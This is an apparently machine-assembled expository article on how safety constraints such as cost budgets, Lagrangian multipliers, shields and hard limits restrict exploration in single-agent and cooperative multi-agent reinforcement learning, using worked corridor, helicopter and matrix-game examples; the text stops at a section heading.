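# How Safety Constraints Limit Exploration in Reinforcement Learning, and What This Means for Learning to Cooperate

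## Background: learning by trial, cost budgets and teams

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by acting, observing what happens and receiving a numerical score for the result, without being shown the correct answers. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the program may do or how much harm it may cause. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error at once, and all receive the same score. Both apply when a team of programs must learn to work together under a rule that limits what its members may try, as with drone swarms or search-and-rescue robots.

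### One robot in a corridor

Two delivery robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends and have to get past each other. We start with the case where only one of them learns. The learner is the agent, and everything it has to deal with, including the other robot, is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state (here, the positions and speeds of both robots), and the agent picks an action, such as driving forward, stopping or steering to one side. The state then changes, and the environment returns a reward, say 10 when the agent reaches the far door and 0 at every other step. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

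A single reward is a poor guide to a policy, because a turn of the wheel now may pay off only several steps later. The agent therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole run with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after five steps contributes 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The measure of a policy is its expected return,

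$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the expectation averages over all the chance events, both those in the corridor and those in the agent's own choices.

The agent starts without knowing how the corridor works, and it can learn how good squeezing along the wall is only by trying it. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them. Suppose that in its early runs the robot backs out of the corridor, drives round the building and arrives late but reliably. If it always repeated the best thing it had found so far, it would keep driving round the building, because none of its data would show that the corridor is faster. Amato (2026) asks in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*: "If agents never experience good behavior, how can they learn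 about it?" A common method, ε-greedy, is to take the best action found so far most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

This field relies mostly on two families of algorithm. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters to make actions that led to higher returns more probable. Both depend on exploration. As Amato notes, the proof that Q-learning converges for a single agent that sees the full state assumes enough exploration. A policy gradient method can only strengthen actions that its policy sometimes takes.

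### A budget for harm

A designer who dislikes collisions could simply subtract points for them. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, object that somebody then has to tune the size of the penalty, and that no fixed penalty guarantees a result within a given limit. The usual alternative keeps harm in a separate account. Alongside the reward, the environment returns a cost c_t, for instance 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and the expected cumulative cost of a policy takes the same form as its expected return:

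$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The designer sets a cost budget d, and the learning problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the budget is called feasible. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process, and Kushwaha and colleagues credit its foundations to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. If a crash ends the run, J_C is close to the probability of a crash, with late crashes counting slightly less. A budget of d = 0.1 therefore allows roughly one crash in ten runs.

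The budget applies to an average, so any single run can still end badly. If even one crash is unacceptable, a stricter safeguard is needed, such as a shield, which removes or replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. The inequality also doesn't specify when it must hold. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as meeting the constraints both during training and at deployment, but a learner can far exceed the budget d during training before reaching a policy that satisfies the constraints.

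Most algorithms attack the constrained problem in its Lagrangian form, which folds the budget into the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The inner minimum makes this the same problem. When a policy exceeds the budget, J_C − d is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low, so that policy can never attain the outer maximum. When a policy stays within the budget, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the expected return.

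In practice the algorithm alternates. It holds λ still and improves the policy a little, which is an ordinary learning problem with the reward r − λc in place of r. Then it moves λ by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

with η a small step size. In words, λ rises while the policy exceeds the budget, falls when the policy meets the budget with room to spare, and stops falling at zero. It works as a price per unit of cost.

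A small invented example shows how λ settles. The robot can squeeze through the corridor, for an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.2, or drive round the building, for a return of 4 and no cost. The budget is 0.1. When λ is 10, the corridor is worth 10 − 10 × 0.2 = 8 and the detour 4, so the robot always takes the corridor, exceeds the budget, and λ rises. When λ is 40, the corridor is worth only 2, so the robot always takes the detour, incurs no cost, and λ falls. The two routes are worth the same at λ = 30. The best feasible policy chooses between them with equal probability, for an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of exactly 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that several constraints together may require such randomised policies, though in this example a single constraint is enough.

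The example is simple because it assumes the numbers for each route are known. A learner has to estimate them from its own attempts, and its early attempts at a difficult manoeuvre are usually its worst.

A developer can also restrict what a learner tries without using a budget. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

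### Two learners and one reward

When both robots learn, they choose their actions at the same time at each step, and the pair of choices is called the joint action. The next state and the reward both depend on the joint action. The reward is a single number that both robots receive, which makes the problem cooperative, since neither robot can gain at the other's expense. Costs can also depend on the joint action, since whether the robots scrape each other depends on what both of them do. A budget can apply to the pair as well as to each robot.

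The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that each robot has only its own sensors. One robot may not see the trolley that the other is pulling, and neither can read the other's plans. Each therefore chooses from the history of its own observations and actions, h_i, and the joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

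$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The product form prevents one robot's choice from depending directly on something that only the other has seen. This restriction makes the problem much harder to solve. Amato compares the worst-case time needed to find an exact solution over a finite number of steps. That time grows polynomially with the size of the problem for one decision-maker who sees the full state, and doubly exponentially, or close to it, for a Dec-POMDP.

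The problem gets harder when both robots learn, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing its behaviour. An estimate that was right last week ("if I steer right, we get through") can be wrong today because the partner has changed its habits. When each agent runs its own Q-learning and ignores that the others are learning too, the process may never settle.

The most common response is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any helpful information, including every robot's observations and actions and the true state of the corridor. After training, each robot acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined the idea, and he includes any information that is available during training but not during execution. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation)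 is a policy gradient method of this kind. It limits how far each update can move an agent's policy, and it evaluates the agents' choices using a value estimate based on joint information. The agents don't need this central estimate, called the critic, after training, so the designer can discard it.

### Good and bad resting points

Each learner adjusts its own policy to what its partners currently do. A team can therefore settle on any joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. When the agents share a reward, "do better" means raising that shared reward.

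The best joint policy is always an equilibrium in this sense. The trouble is that worse ones can be equilibria as well. Suppose that each robot must commit itself, on entering the corridor, to its own right-hand or its own left-hand side. If both keep right, they pass each other and come out next to the doors they are heading for. If both keep left they also pass, but each then has to cross the corridor again, which takes time. If one keeps right and the other left, they meet nose to nose against the same wall. With invented numbers, the shared reward is:

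| | Robot B keeps right | Robot B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps right** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot A keeps left** | 0 | 4 |

Both robots keeping right is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches sides alone reduces the reward from 10 to 0. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium, because switching alone reduces the reward from 4 to 0. Each robot's best response to a partner who keeps left is therefore to keep left, even though the team collects less than half of the available reward. To get from 4 to 10, both robots have to switch in the same run.

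Convergence guarantees do not remove the problem. Some team algorithms update the agents one after another and, under full observation, provably improve the shared return at every step. But Amato points out that even these algorithms are only guaranteed to reach some Nash equilibrium, which may be good or bad.

### How a constraint could hide cooperation

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* that constraints limit the exploration a team needs to discover the joint behaviour that solves its task. They say a constrained team is therefore liable to favour safety so heavily that it never learns to do the task well, and they expect the damage to be greater for teams than for a single agent.

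In the corridor, two practised robots can pass without touching, so even a tight budget allows it. Two beginners will bump into each other many times before they learn how, and every bump adds cost. While the pair is over budget, λ keeps growing, and Aydeniz and colleagues note that it has no upper limit in this family of methods. Before long, trying to pass scores worse than waiting at the entrance, which achieves nothing but adds no cost. The team may therefore never find the good joint policy, even though the constraint permits it.

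A constrained team can also earn less because the most rewarding joint strategy breaks the budget, however well the team performs it. The constraint then excludes that strategy on purpose, and the designer has chosen to accept less reward in exchange for safety. The argument about exploration concerns strategies that would satisfy the budget once learned. If we know only that the constrained team earns less than the unconstrained one, we cannot tell the two cases apart.

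At this stage the argument is little more than a plausible chain of reasoning. Aydeniz and colleagues take its steps largely from earlier work and use them to motivate a remedy. Amato repeats the observation in his discussion of safe methods but credits it to them, so this is not an independent finding.

More exploration may not always help a team. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, agree that successful coordination is a very small part of what a team could do, and that trial and error alone has difficulty finding it. They also warn that exploration can destroy coordination that a team already has. When one agent tries something new, the shared reward drops temporarily, and its partners learn from the drop as if it were a failure and fall back on behavior that is stable for each of them individually.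 *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about teams whose members share one policy, where small disturbances from exploration can spread from agent to agent and disrupt cooperation. If so, a constraint that reduces exploration might help a team that has already learned to coordinate, while holding back one that has not.

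## What different safety constraints stop a learner from trying

Safety constraints differ greatly in what they stop a learner from trying. A cost budget doesn't forbid any particular action, but a hard limit can block off whole parts of an environment before the learner has seen them. These effects appear even with one robot and no partner, where they are easier to follow.

### Four kinds of rule

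A budget on expected cumulative cost, J_C(π) ≤ d, limits a policy's average cost over its runs, so it rules out policies but never particular actions. With a budget of one crash in ten runs, a robot may try a manoeuvre that always ends in a crash, as long as it does so in at most one run in ten. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety guarantees into three levels. Expected-cost budgets belong to the lowest, where a method only encourages safe behaviour. At the middle level, a safety condition holds with at least a stated probability, and at the top level it always holds.

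A constraint on an average can still allow frequent violations. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learner controlled a quadrotor under a multiplier with a budget of 0.01, but it broke the hard limit at a rate of 35.4% in its best saved version and 59.35% in its final one. When a safety test replaced every action that it predicted would cause a violation, the rate was zero by construction.

A hard limit applies to every step of every run. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, write it as

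$$c_h(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \le \bar c \quad \text{at every step } h,$$

where c_h is a safety value for moving from one state to the next through the chosen action, and c̄ is a fixed threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque limit of a robot arm as an example, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. An action is unsafe if it has any chance, however small, of breaking the limit, and a state is unsafe if every action in it is unsafe.

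The limit rules out actions that break it, as well as actions that are harmless now but may lead to an unsafe state. It also rules out any earlier action that may leave the learner with no choice but to take one of these. Shi and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last step, keeping an action only if it respects the limit and every state it may lead to is safe at the next step.

A quite different idea of safety is that the agent must always be able to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from ergodicity, the property that an agent in any state can reach any other state by following a suitable policy. Informally, they write, an environment is ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again, so its environment isn't ergodic. They ask the learner to preserve the way back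 with a chosen probability δ. An exploring policy π_o that starts from a home state s₀ is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here T is the time at which somebody recalls the agent, S_T is its state at that time, and B equals 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The outermost average runs over β, the learner's beliefs about how the environment works.

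This rule allows bumps and scratches but forbids plans that are too likely to strand the agent. No list of forbidden states can reproduce it. Suppose a robot has a 5% risk of getting stuck each time it crosses an icy patch. A round trip crosses the patch twice, so the robot gets home with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. Over ten round trips, that probability falls to 0.36. If the required probability of return is δ = 0.8, the rule permits one round trip and forbids ten, even though both plans use the same action in the same place.

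The rule also excludes trips that have a way back if the learner doesn't know it. For example, a robot may face a pit with two exits, one leading home and the other to a dead end, without knowing which is which. Whichever exit leads home, some return policy would use it, but the robot has to commit to one policy, so it is not allowed to enter the pit if δ is high.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but this stops the learner from making some safe trips.

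A shield works from outside the learner, removing or replacing unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer computes the shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of how the environment responds. The specification is a statement in temporal logic, a language for rules about the order and timing of events. It can express that the water in a tank must never fall below one litre, or that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

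The computation treats safety as a game between the system and its environment. The shield keeps only those actions after which the system can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to brake while the car can still stop before the edge. A pre-emptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

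Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to interfere as little as possible, as judged by the simplified model. The model must overestimate danger rather than underestimate it, so a coarse model makes the shield block harmless actions too. A shield therefore enforces a hard limit plus any extra caution the model adds.

Newer shields often allow a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) define an action's risk as the probability of eventually breaking the rule after taking it, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. The shield allows only actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones.

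The number of steps such a shield looks ahead can matter as much as its threshold. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) gave a learner a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger builds up over 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, the learner took the more rewarding road, earned 9.57 and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, earned 5.12 and had no unsafe runs. The lower reward is not a failure of exploration, because the shield is meant to exclude the dangerous road.

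### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Any of these rules can apply during training, at deployment, or both, and the timing affects how much the learner can explore. If a designer trains a drone in a simulator and cares only about the finished policy, the drone can crash ten thousand times and learn from each crash. The rule then restricts which policies the designer may release, without necessarily stopping the learner from trying anything. On real hardware every crash costs money, so the rule has to apply from the first attempt.

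Brorholt and colleagues list three goals for a learner in the real world: a safe final policy, a high reward and few violations during training. They point out that the third goal competes directly with the other two. A learner that explores cautiously may miss a faster route or a safer one, so avoiding violations during training can make the final policy less safe.

The Lagrangian method allows constraint violations during training, but its multiplier changes the learner's objective from the first updates and so influences what the learner tries throughout. The learner can therefore explore less without being safe while it learns.

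### Caution that never meets the evidence

A learner gets data only about the actions it takes. If a rule forbids an action by mistake, the learner collects no data that could show the mistake.

The robot can again squeeze through the corridor, for an expected return of 10, or drive round the building, for a return of 4. This time, the corridor's true crash risk is 2%, and the safety rule permits any route whose estimated risk is at most 5%. The designer lets the robot drive the corridor ten times before the rule takes effect.

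If the true risk is 2%, the chance of at least one crash in those ten runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single crash puts the estimate at 10%, and the rule then bars the robot from the corridor. From then on the robot drives round the building, so it collects no new data on the corridor and the estimate stays at 10% however long training lasts. Another hundred corridor runs with two crashes would have lowered the estimate to 3 in 110, or 2.7%, and the robot would have been allowed to use the corridor again.

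The robot can recover from the opposite mistake, underestimating the risk. If the true risk were 20% and the first ten runs happened to go well, the robot would keep using the corridor, crash, and raise its estimate until the rule closed the route. A robot that overestimates the risk stays out of the corridor, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

A safety rule can keep the robot from ever trying a route, even without bad luck. Suppose a careful designer keeps every route closed until the data show, with 95% confidence, that its crash risk is no more than 5%. This takes 59 runs in a row without a crash, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. An untried route has no runs, so if the rule applies from the start, the route stays closed.

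Brorholt and colleagues encountered this problem in experiments with a shield that improves during training. Their learner knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. It counts the outcomes and uses the counts to calculate an interval for each probability. After every 1,000 runs, it recomputes the shield, by default using the worst-case probabilities within those intervals. They note that such a shield cannot distinguish actions that have proved dangerous from those that have rarely been tried.

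The experiments used five small simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. The learner took a random action in 5% of its steps, chosen from all actions in one version and only from those the shield allowed in the other. Learners that stayed inside the shield eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments this did no harm, because the first route was good enough. In two others, where the learner had to get around a predator or collect checkpoints near a gravity well, it kept the learner from finding better routes. Allowing random actions outside the shield can remedy this, but it leaves the learner unprotected during those steps.

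The gravity environment also gives an idea of how much reward a learner can lose when it lacks data. With a shield that Brorholt and colleagues computed from the true probabilities, the final policy earned 19.86 on average and had a 4.5% risk of an unsafe run. With the shield that the learner built from its own data, the final policy earned less than half as much, 8.27, and the risk was only slightly lower, at 3.9%.

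In a task of avoiding another aircraft, the cautious shield did not lead to a safer policy. The learner first found an imperfect route, which looked relatively safe because the learner had more data about it than about any other route. The shield then kept the learner on that route, even though an unexplored one might have been safer. The learner earned slightly more reward than with the shield computed from the true probabilities, because it took slightly more risk.

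With very little data, the designer may be unable to build a shield at all. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small samples from a slippery version of Pac-Man left so much uncertainty that no shield could reach the required probability of safety.

A safety constraint limits exploration most when evidence about one action doesn't apply to any other. If safe trials also count as evidence about similar actions, the learner can gradually try actions the constraint had ruled out, as it does with algorithms that expand a set of safe actions.

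### A price that rises faster than skill

A multiplier can make an option unattractive before the learner has had time to become good at it, though it never rules the option out permanently.

A helicopter is learning to fly under a budget of 0.1 crashes per flight (the numbers are again invented). A skilled policy would meet the budget, with a reward of 10 and 0.05 expected crashes per flight. The beginner's flights have a reward of 1 and 0.8 expected crashes, while staying on the ground gives no reward and causes no crashes. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and the step size η is 1, so each update in which the beginner flies raises λ by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. After two such updates, λ is 1.4 and flying is worth 1 − 1.4 × 0.8 = −0.12, which is less than staying on the ground. Skilled flight would still be worth 10 − 1.4 × 0.05 = 9.93, but the learner has no data on it because it has never flown skilfully.

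On the ground the cost is zero, so λ falls by 0.1 per update. Once it drops below 1.25, the learner takes off again, and the next update raises λ by 0.7. The helicopter soon settles into flying in one update out of eight. The budget alone determines this share, because at 0.8 crashes per attempt, an average of 0.1 allows one attempt in eight. Practice therefore takes eight times as long as it would without the constraint. If the beginner improves slightly with each flight, the cost per attempt falls, the budget allows more practice, and the learner still eventually learns to fly well.

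Theory supports this hopeful ending, at least in the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites earlier work by Paternain and colleagues showing that the Lagrangian method converges to the best feasible policy given infinite data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) similarly concludes that convergence is asymptotically no worse than in standard reinforcement learning when a learner relies on a deliberately cautious estimate of how safe each state is. So a multiplier or a cautious estimate does its damage within a finite amount of training, which is all that is possible in practice.

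During that time, a policy gradient learner can do worse than the learner in the helicopter example, which switches cleanly between flying and waiting. A policy gradient method changes its probabilities gradually. While λ is high, it may make take-off so improbable that the learner hardly ever samples it. When λ falls, the learner then has almost no take-offs to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the policy violates the constraint if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overly conservative if λ reacts too aggressively, and that the combined updates to the policy and λ can oscillate.

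In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the constraint keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour rather than preventing harm. Early in training, its multiplier λ quickly rose above 1, so the constraint drove most of the changes to the policy. As the policy came closer to the demonstrations, λ fell and settled at about 0.3, and the reward regained its influence. This early dominance of the constraint may well be useful, because demonstrations contain information about how to do the task. A safety cost contains information only about what to avoid, so a learner that follows it alone has no reason to attempt the task.

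### Random actions near an edge

Many learners explore by sometimes choosing actions at random, and a random action can break the rule. Suppose a robot with an already perfect policy walks along a ledge for 100 steps, and at each step one of its four possible actions takes it over the edge. With ε = 0.05, the value that Brorholt and colleagues use, it picks a random action in 5% of its steps, so the risk of falling is 1.25% per step and 1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 72%, over the whole walk. To limit the risk to one fall in ten runs, the designer would have to cut ε to about 0.4%, less than a tenth of the original exploration.

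In a policy gradient method, the randomness is part of the policy, so every fall it causes counts towards J_C and raises λ. The learner can lower J_C by getting better at walking or by becoming less random. Becoming less random is often quicker, and it can happen before the learner has found out which way to walk. Turning up the randomness to compensate for a strict budget may therefore achieve little, because the extra accidents use up the budget meant for exploration.

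A pre-emptive shield avoids this problem. It removes the step over the edge and lets the robot choose at random among the other three actions. But this works only if the shield has the correct location for the edge.

### Why the usual proofs fail

Many exploration methods with guarantees add a bonus to the value of anything the learner has rarely tried. R-MAX, a classic example, adds the largest possible reward to every transition that the learner doesn't yet know well. The learner then tries those transitions and either finds a high reward or collects data that correct the estimate. This assumes that the learner can recover from whatever it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that almost all such methods treat ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, and that their efficiency guarantees no longer hold when it fails.

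The assumption that a learner could end up in any state from anywhere cannot hold under a hard limit. Shi and colleagues point out that if the learner could end up in the unsafe states from anywhere, no algorithm could respect the limit at every step. The usual proofs also show that in every state, the learner's value estimate, including the bonus, is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. This state-by-state comparison no longer works when a limit closes off parts of the environment, because the learner and the best safe policy may visit different states.

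Shi and colleagues measure how well a learner does by its regret, the total reward that it loses over K runs compared with the best safe policy:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \Big).$$

V^{π_k}(s₁) is the expected reward of the policy used in run k, starting from state s₁, and V* is the expected reward of the best policy that never breaks the limit. Regret therefore doesn't count reward that can only be earned by breaking the limit. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. The robot that lost its corridor earns 6 less reward than the best safe policy in every later run, so its regret after K runs is about 6K, which is linear.

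No safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, Shi and colleagues state, unless the learner knows in advance which next states are possible. For every state s, action a and step h, it needs the set

$$\mathcal{S}_h(s,a) = \{\, s' : P_h(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}.$$

The learner needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities. For instance, before a robot first squeezes along a wall, it must know whether it could tip over, but not how likely that is.

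The claim rests on a short argument rather than a formal theorem. If the learner wrongly believes that an action could lead to an unsafe state, it can never try that action, and if the best policy relies on the action, the learner falls short of that policy in every run. If it overlooks an unsafe state that the action can lead to, it risks ending up there each time it takes the action.

Shi and colleagues also assume that the learner starts out knowing at least one way to get through a whole run safely, including the safety values along the way. Without this knowledge, it could not be sure of surviving its first run. This starting plan may earn very little reward.

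With this knowledge, and under some further assumptions, learning becomes possible. The main ones are that the transition probabilities and safety values are linear functions of m known features, and that rewards and safe transitions change smoothly with those features. Their algorithm then respects the limit at every step of every run with high probability, and its regret is at most of the order

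$$\frac{m H^3 \sqrt{mK}}{\Delta},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in a run, and Δ is a measure of slack, roughly the distance between the known safe plan and the limit. Because the regret grows with the square root of K, a hundred times as many runs bring only ten times the total loss.

Shi and colleagues also prove that, given enough runs, any safe algorithm has regret of at least H/(24Δ²). Halving the slack Δ quadruples this minimum, so a learner whose only known plan is close to the limit has to learn slowly.

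The linear features matter a lot here because they let safe runs provide evidence about actions the learner hasn't tried. Brorholt and colleagues' learner also knew which next states were possible, but it still got stuck when it stayed inside its shield. It kept separate counts for each action in each state, so it couldn't use data about one route to learn about another.

The impossibility claim applies to rules that allow no violations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also includes a shield for learners that don't know the possible next states, but that shield is designed only to keep the learner safe with a set probability.

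### When a constraint speeds learning

Some of the actions that a constraint rules out are worthless to a learner, which may be better off without them. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and that one of four actions is fatal at each step. A beginner that acts at random survives all 20 steps with probability 0.75²⁰, or about once in 315 runs, so it gets almost no data about the later part of the task. With a shield that removes the fatal action, it survives all 20 steps every time.

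Pranger and Könighofer found this kind of benefit in two small grid worlds in an extension of the MiniGrid library, averaging each result over five runs. In the first world, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, where it slips sideways with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With a shield at a risk threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

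An adversary patrols the second world. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it and loses 0.01 with every step. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary properly. Its reward stayed low, and the number of catches rose steadily. Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shield handles avoidance, so the agent is free to learn the task.

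These shields used an exact model of each grid world, which the software generated from the world's definition, so they did not rely on estimates of where the danger was. Few real designers have such a model. The environments were small and came from the developers of the shielding tool.

Older experiments support this. Moldovan and Abbeel compared their return rule with ordinary exploration bonuses, including on simulated Martian terrain. They found that the safe method explored better in non-ergodic environments, because an agent that gets stuck early learns little about the rest of the map.

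Shields can also help when data are scarce. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learners trained only on a fixed set of recorded data, and those with shields needed less data to reach the same final performance as those without. With little data, a learner easily overrates a bad action, and the shield removes some of the worst actions. But these learners don't explore, so the result shows a shield's benefit without measuring how much it limits exploration.

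Whether a constraint helps or hurts learning should depend first on how accurate the information behind it is. If a designer has an accurate model of the danger, a shield removes fatal actions and little else. It should speed learning most where a failure ends the run and keeps the learner from exploring further. If the learner has to estimate the danger from its own early attempts, the constraint also blocks safe routes that the learner is still unsure about. This should hurt learning most where the best route passes through states the learner has rarely visited.

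With a multiplier, the outcome depends more on how much of the safety budget a beginner's attempts use. When the first clumsy attempts already stay within the budget, the learner loses almost nothing. The helicopter's first flights used eight times the budget, so it spent most of its training on the ground.

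## Why good joint strategies are hard to find by trial and error

The helicopter's early flights went badly because the learner was still unskilled. In a team, an action can go badly even when an agent carries it out perfectly, because the result also depends on what a partner chooses at the same time. This dependence can make a team settle on a poor joint strategy even without safety constraints.

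### The penalty game and the climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of agents that play the same one-round game over and over. Both agents pick one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the same reward. In the penalty game the rewards are as follows, where k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
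|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | k | 0 | 10 |

The team does best when both agents choose A or both choose C. If one chooses A and the other chooses C, the team receives the penalty k, even though each agent was aiming for a good outcome. Action B yields little reward, but never less than 0.

Each agent uses Q-learning, which in a one-round game has no later rewards to count and so reduces to

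$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)),$$

with α the learning rate. The agent chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and a "temperature" that falls over time controls how random its choices still are. At the start they are almost uniformly random. Against a random partner, A and C each earn (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average and B earns 2/3, so B looks best as soon as k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30. Both agents therefore turn to B at about the same time. From then on B pays a steady 2, and an agent that tries A or C alone gets 0.

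Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty between 0 and −100 and averaged their results over 100 trials. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the two best joint actions. At −100, Claus and Boutilier consider it virtually certain that the agents will settle on B. With a mild penalty, the agents can still reach one of the best joint actions by luck, because a few early matches may leave A or C with a high estimate.

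A careful choice of temperatures can do the same. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) got plain Q-learning agents to a best joint action in 97% of 500 trials at k = −100. They tuned the temperature schedule largely by trial and error and found that changing a single setting could turn success into failure.

Even with tuning, plain Q-learning succeeded in only 16% of trials in Claus and Boutilier's other example, the climbing game:

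| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, Agent 1 gets an average reward of −6.33 with A, −5.67 with B and 1.67 with C, so it learns to play C. Agent 2 does the same for similar reasons. When both play C, the reward is 5. Agent 1 can raise it to 6 by switching to B, and Agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. The agents get stuck there because, as in the corridor, only a simultaneous switch would help, in this case to A. If one agent switches to A alone, the reward drops from 7 to −30.

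A little continued exploration doesn't get the agents out of a poor equilibrium. Suppose both have settled on B but choose at random in 5% of rounds. When one tries A, its partner plays A one time in 60 and B 58 times in 60, so A earns about −28.8 on average. Claus and Boutilier prove that, under suitable conditions, such agents almost surely reach some equilibrium. But one condition is that exploration fades away, and the less the agents explore, the less likely they are to leave a poor equilibrium together.

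### Agents that know the whole table

It would be natural to blame the agents' ignorance, since each of them sees only its own action and the reward. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe what the partner chose. Such an agent learns a separate value for every cell of the table and counts how often its partner has taken each action. It then rates its own action a₁ by

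$$EV(a_1) = \sum_{a_2} Q(a_1, a_2)\,\Pr(a_2),$$

where Pr(a₂) is the share of past rounds in which the partner played a₂.

These agents did little better than agents that ignored each other. In a simple game that pays 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, they coordinated only somewhat sooner. In the penalty game, larger penalties hurt both kinds of agents in the same way.

This happens because the formula multiplies the reward of 10 for playing A with A by the small probability that the partner plays A, even though a joint-action learner may have learned that reward correctly. The result is roughly the average that an independent learner would reach. The counts can even slow learning, because a long record of a partner's old habit outweighs recent evidence that the partner has changed. To escape from B, an agent would have to act on what its partner could do, but this rule uses only the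 partner's past actions.

### Relative overgeneralisation

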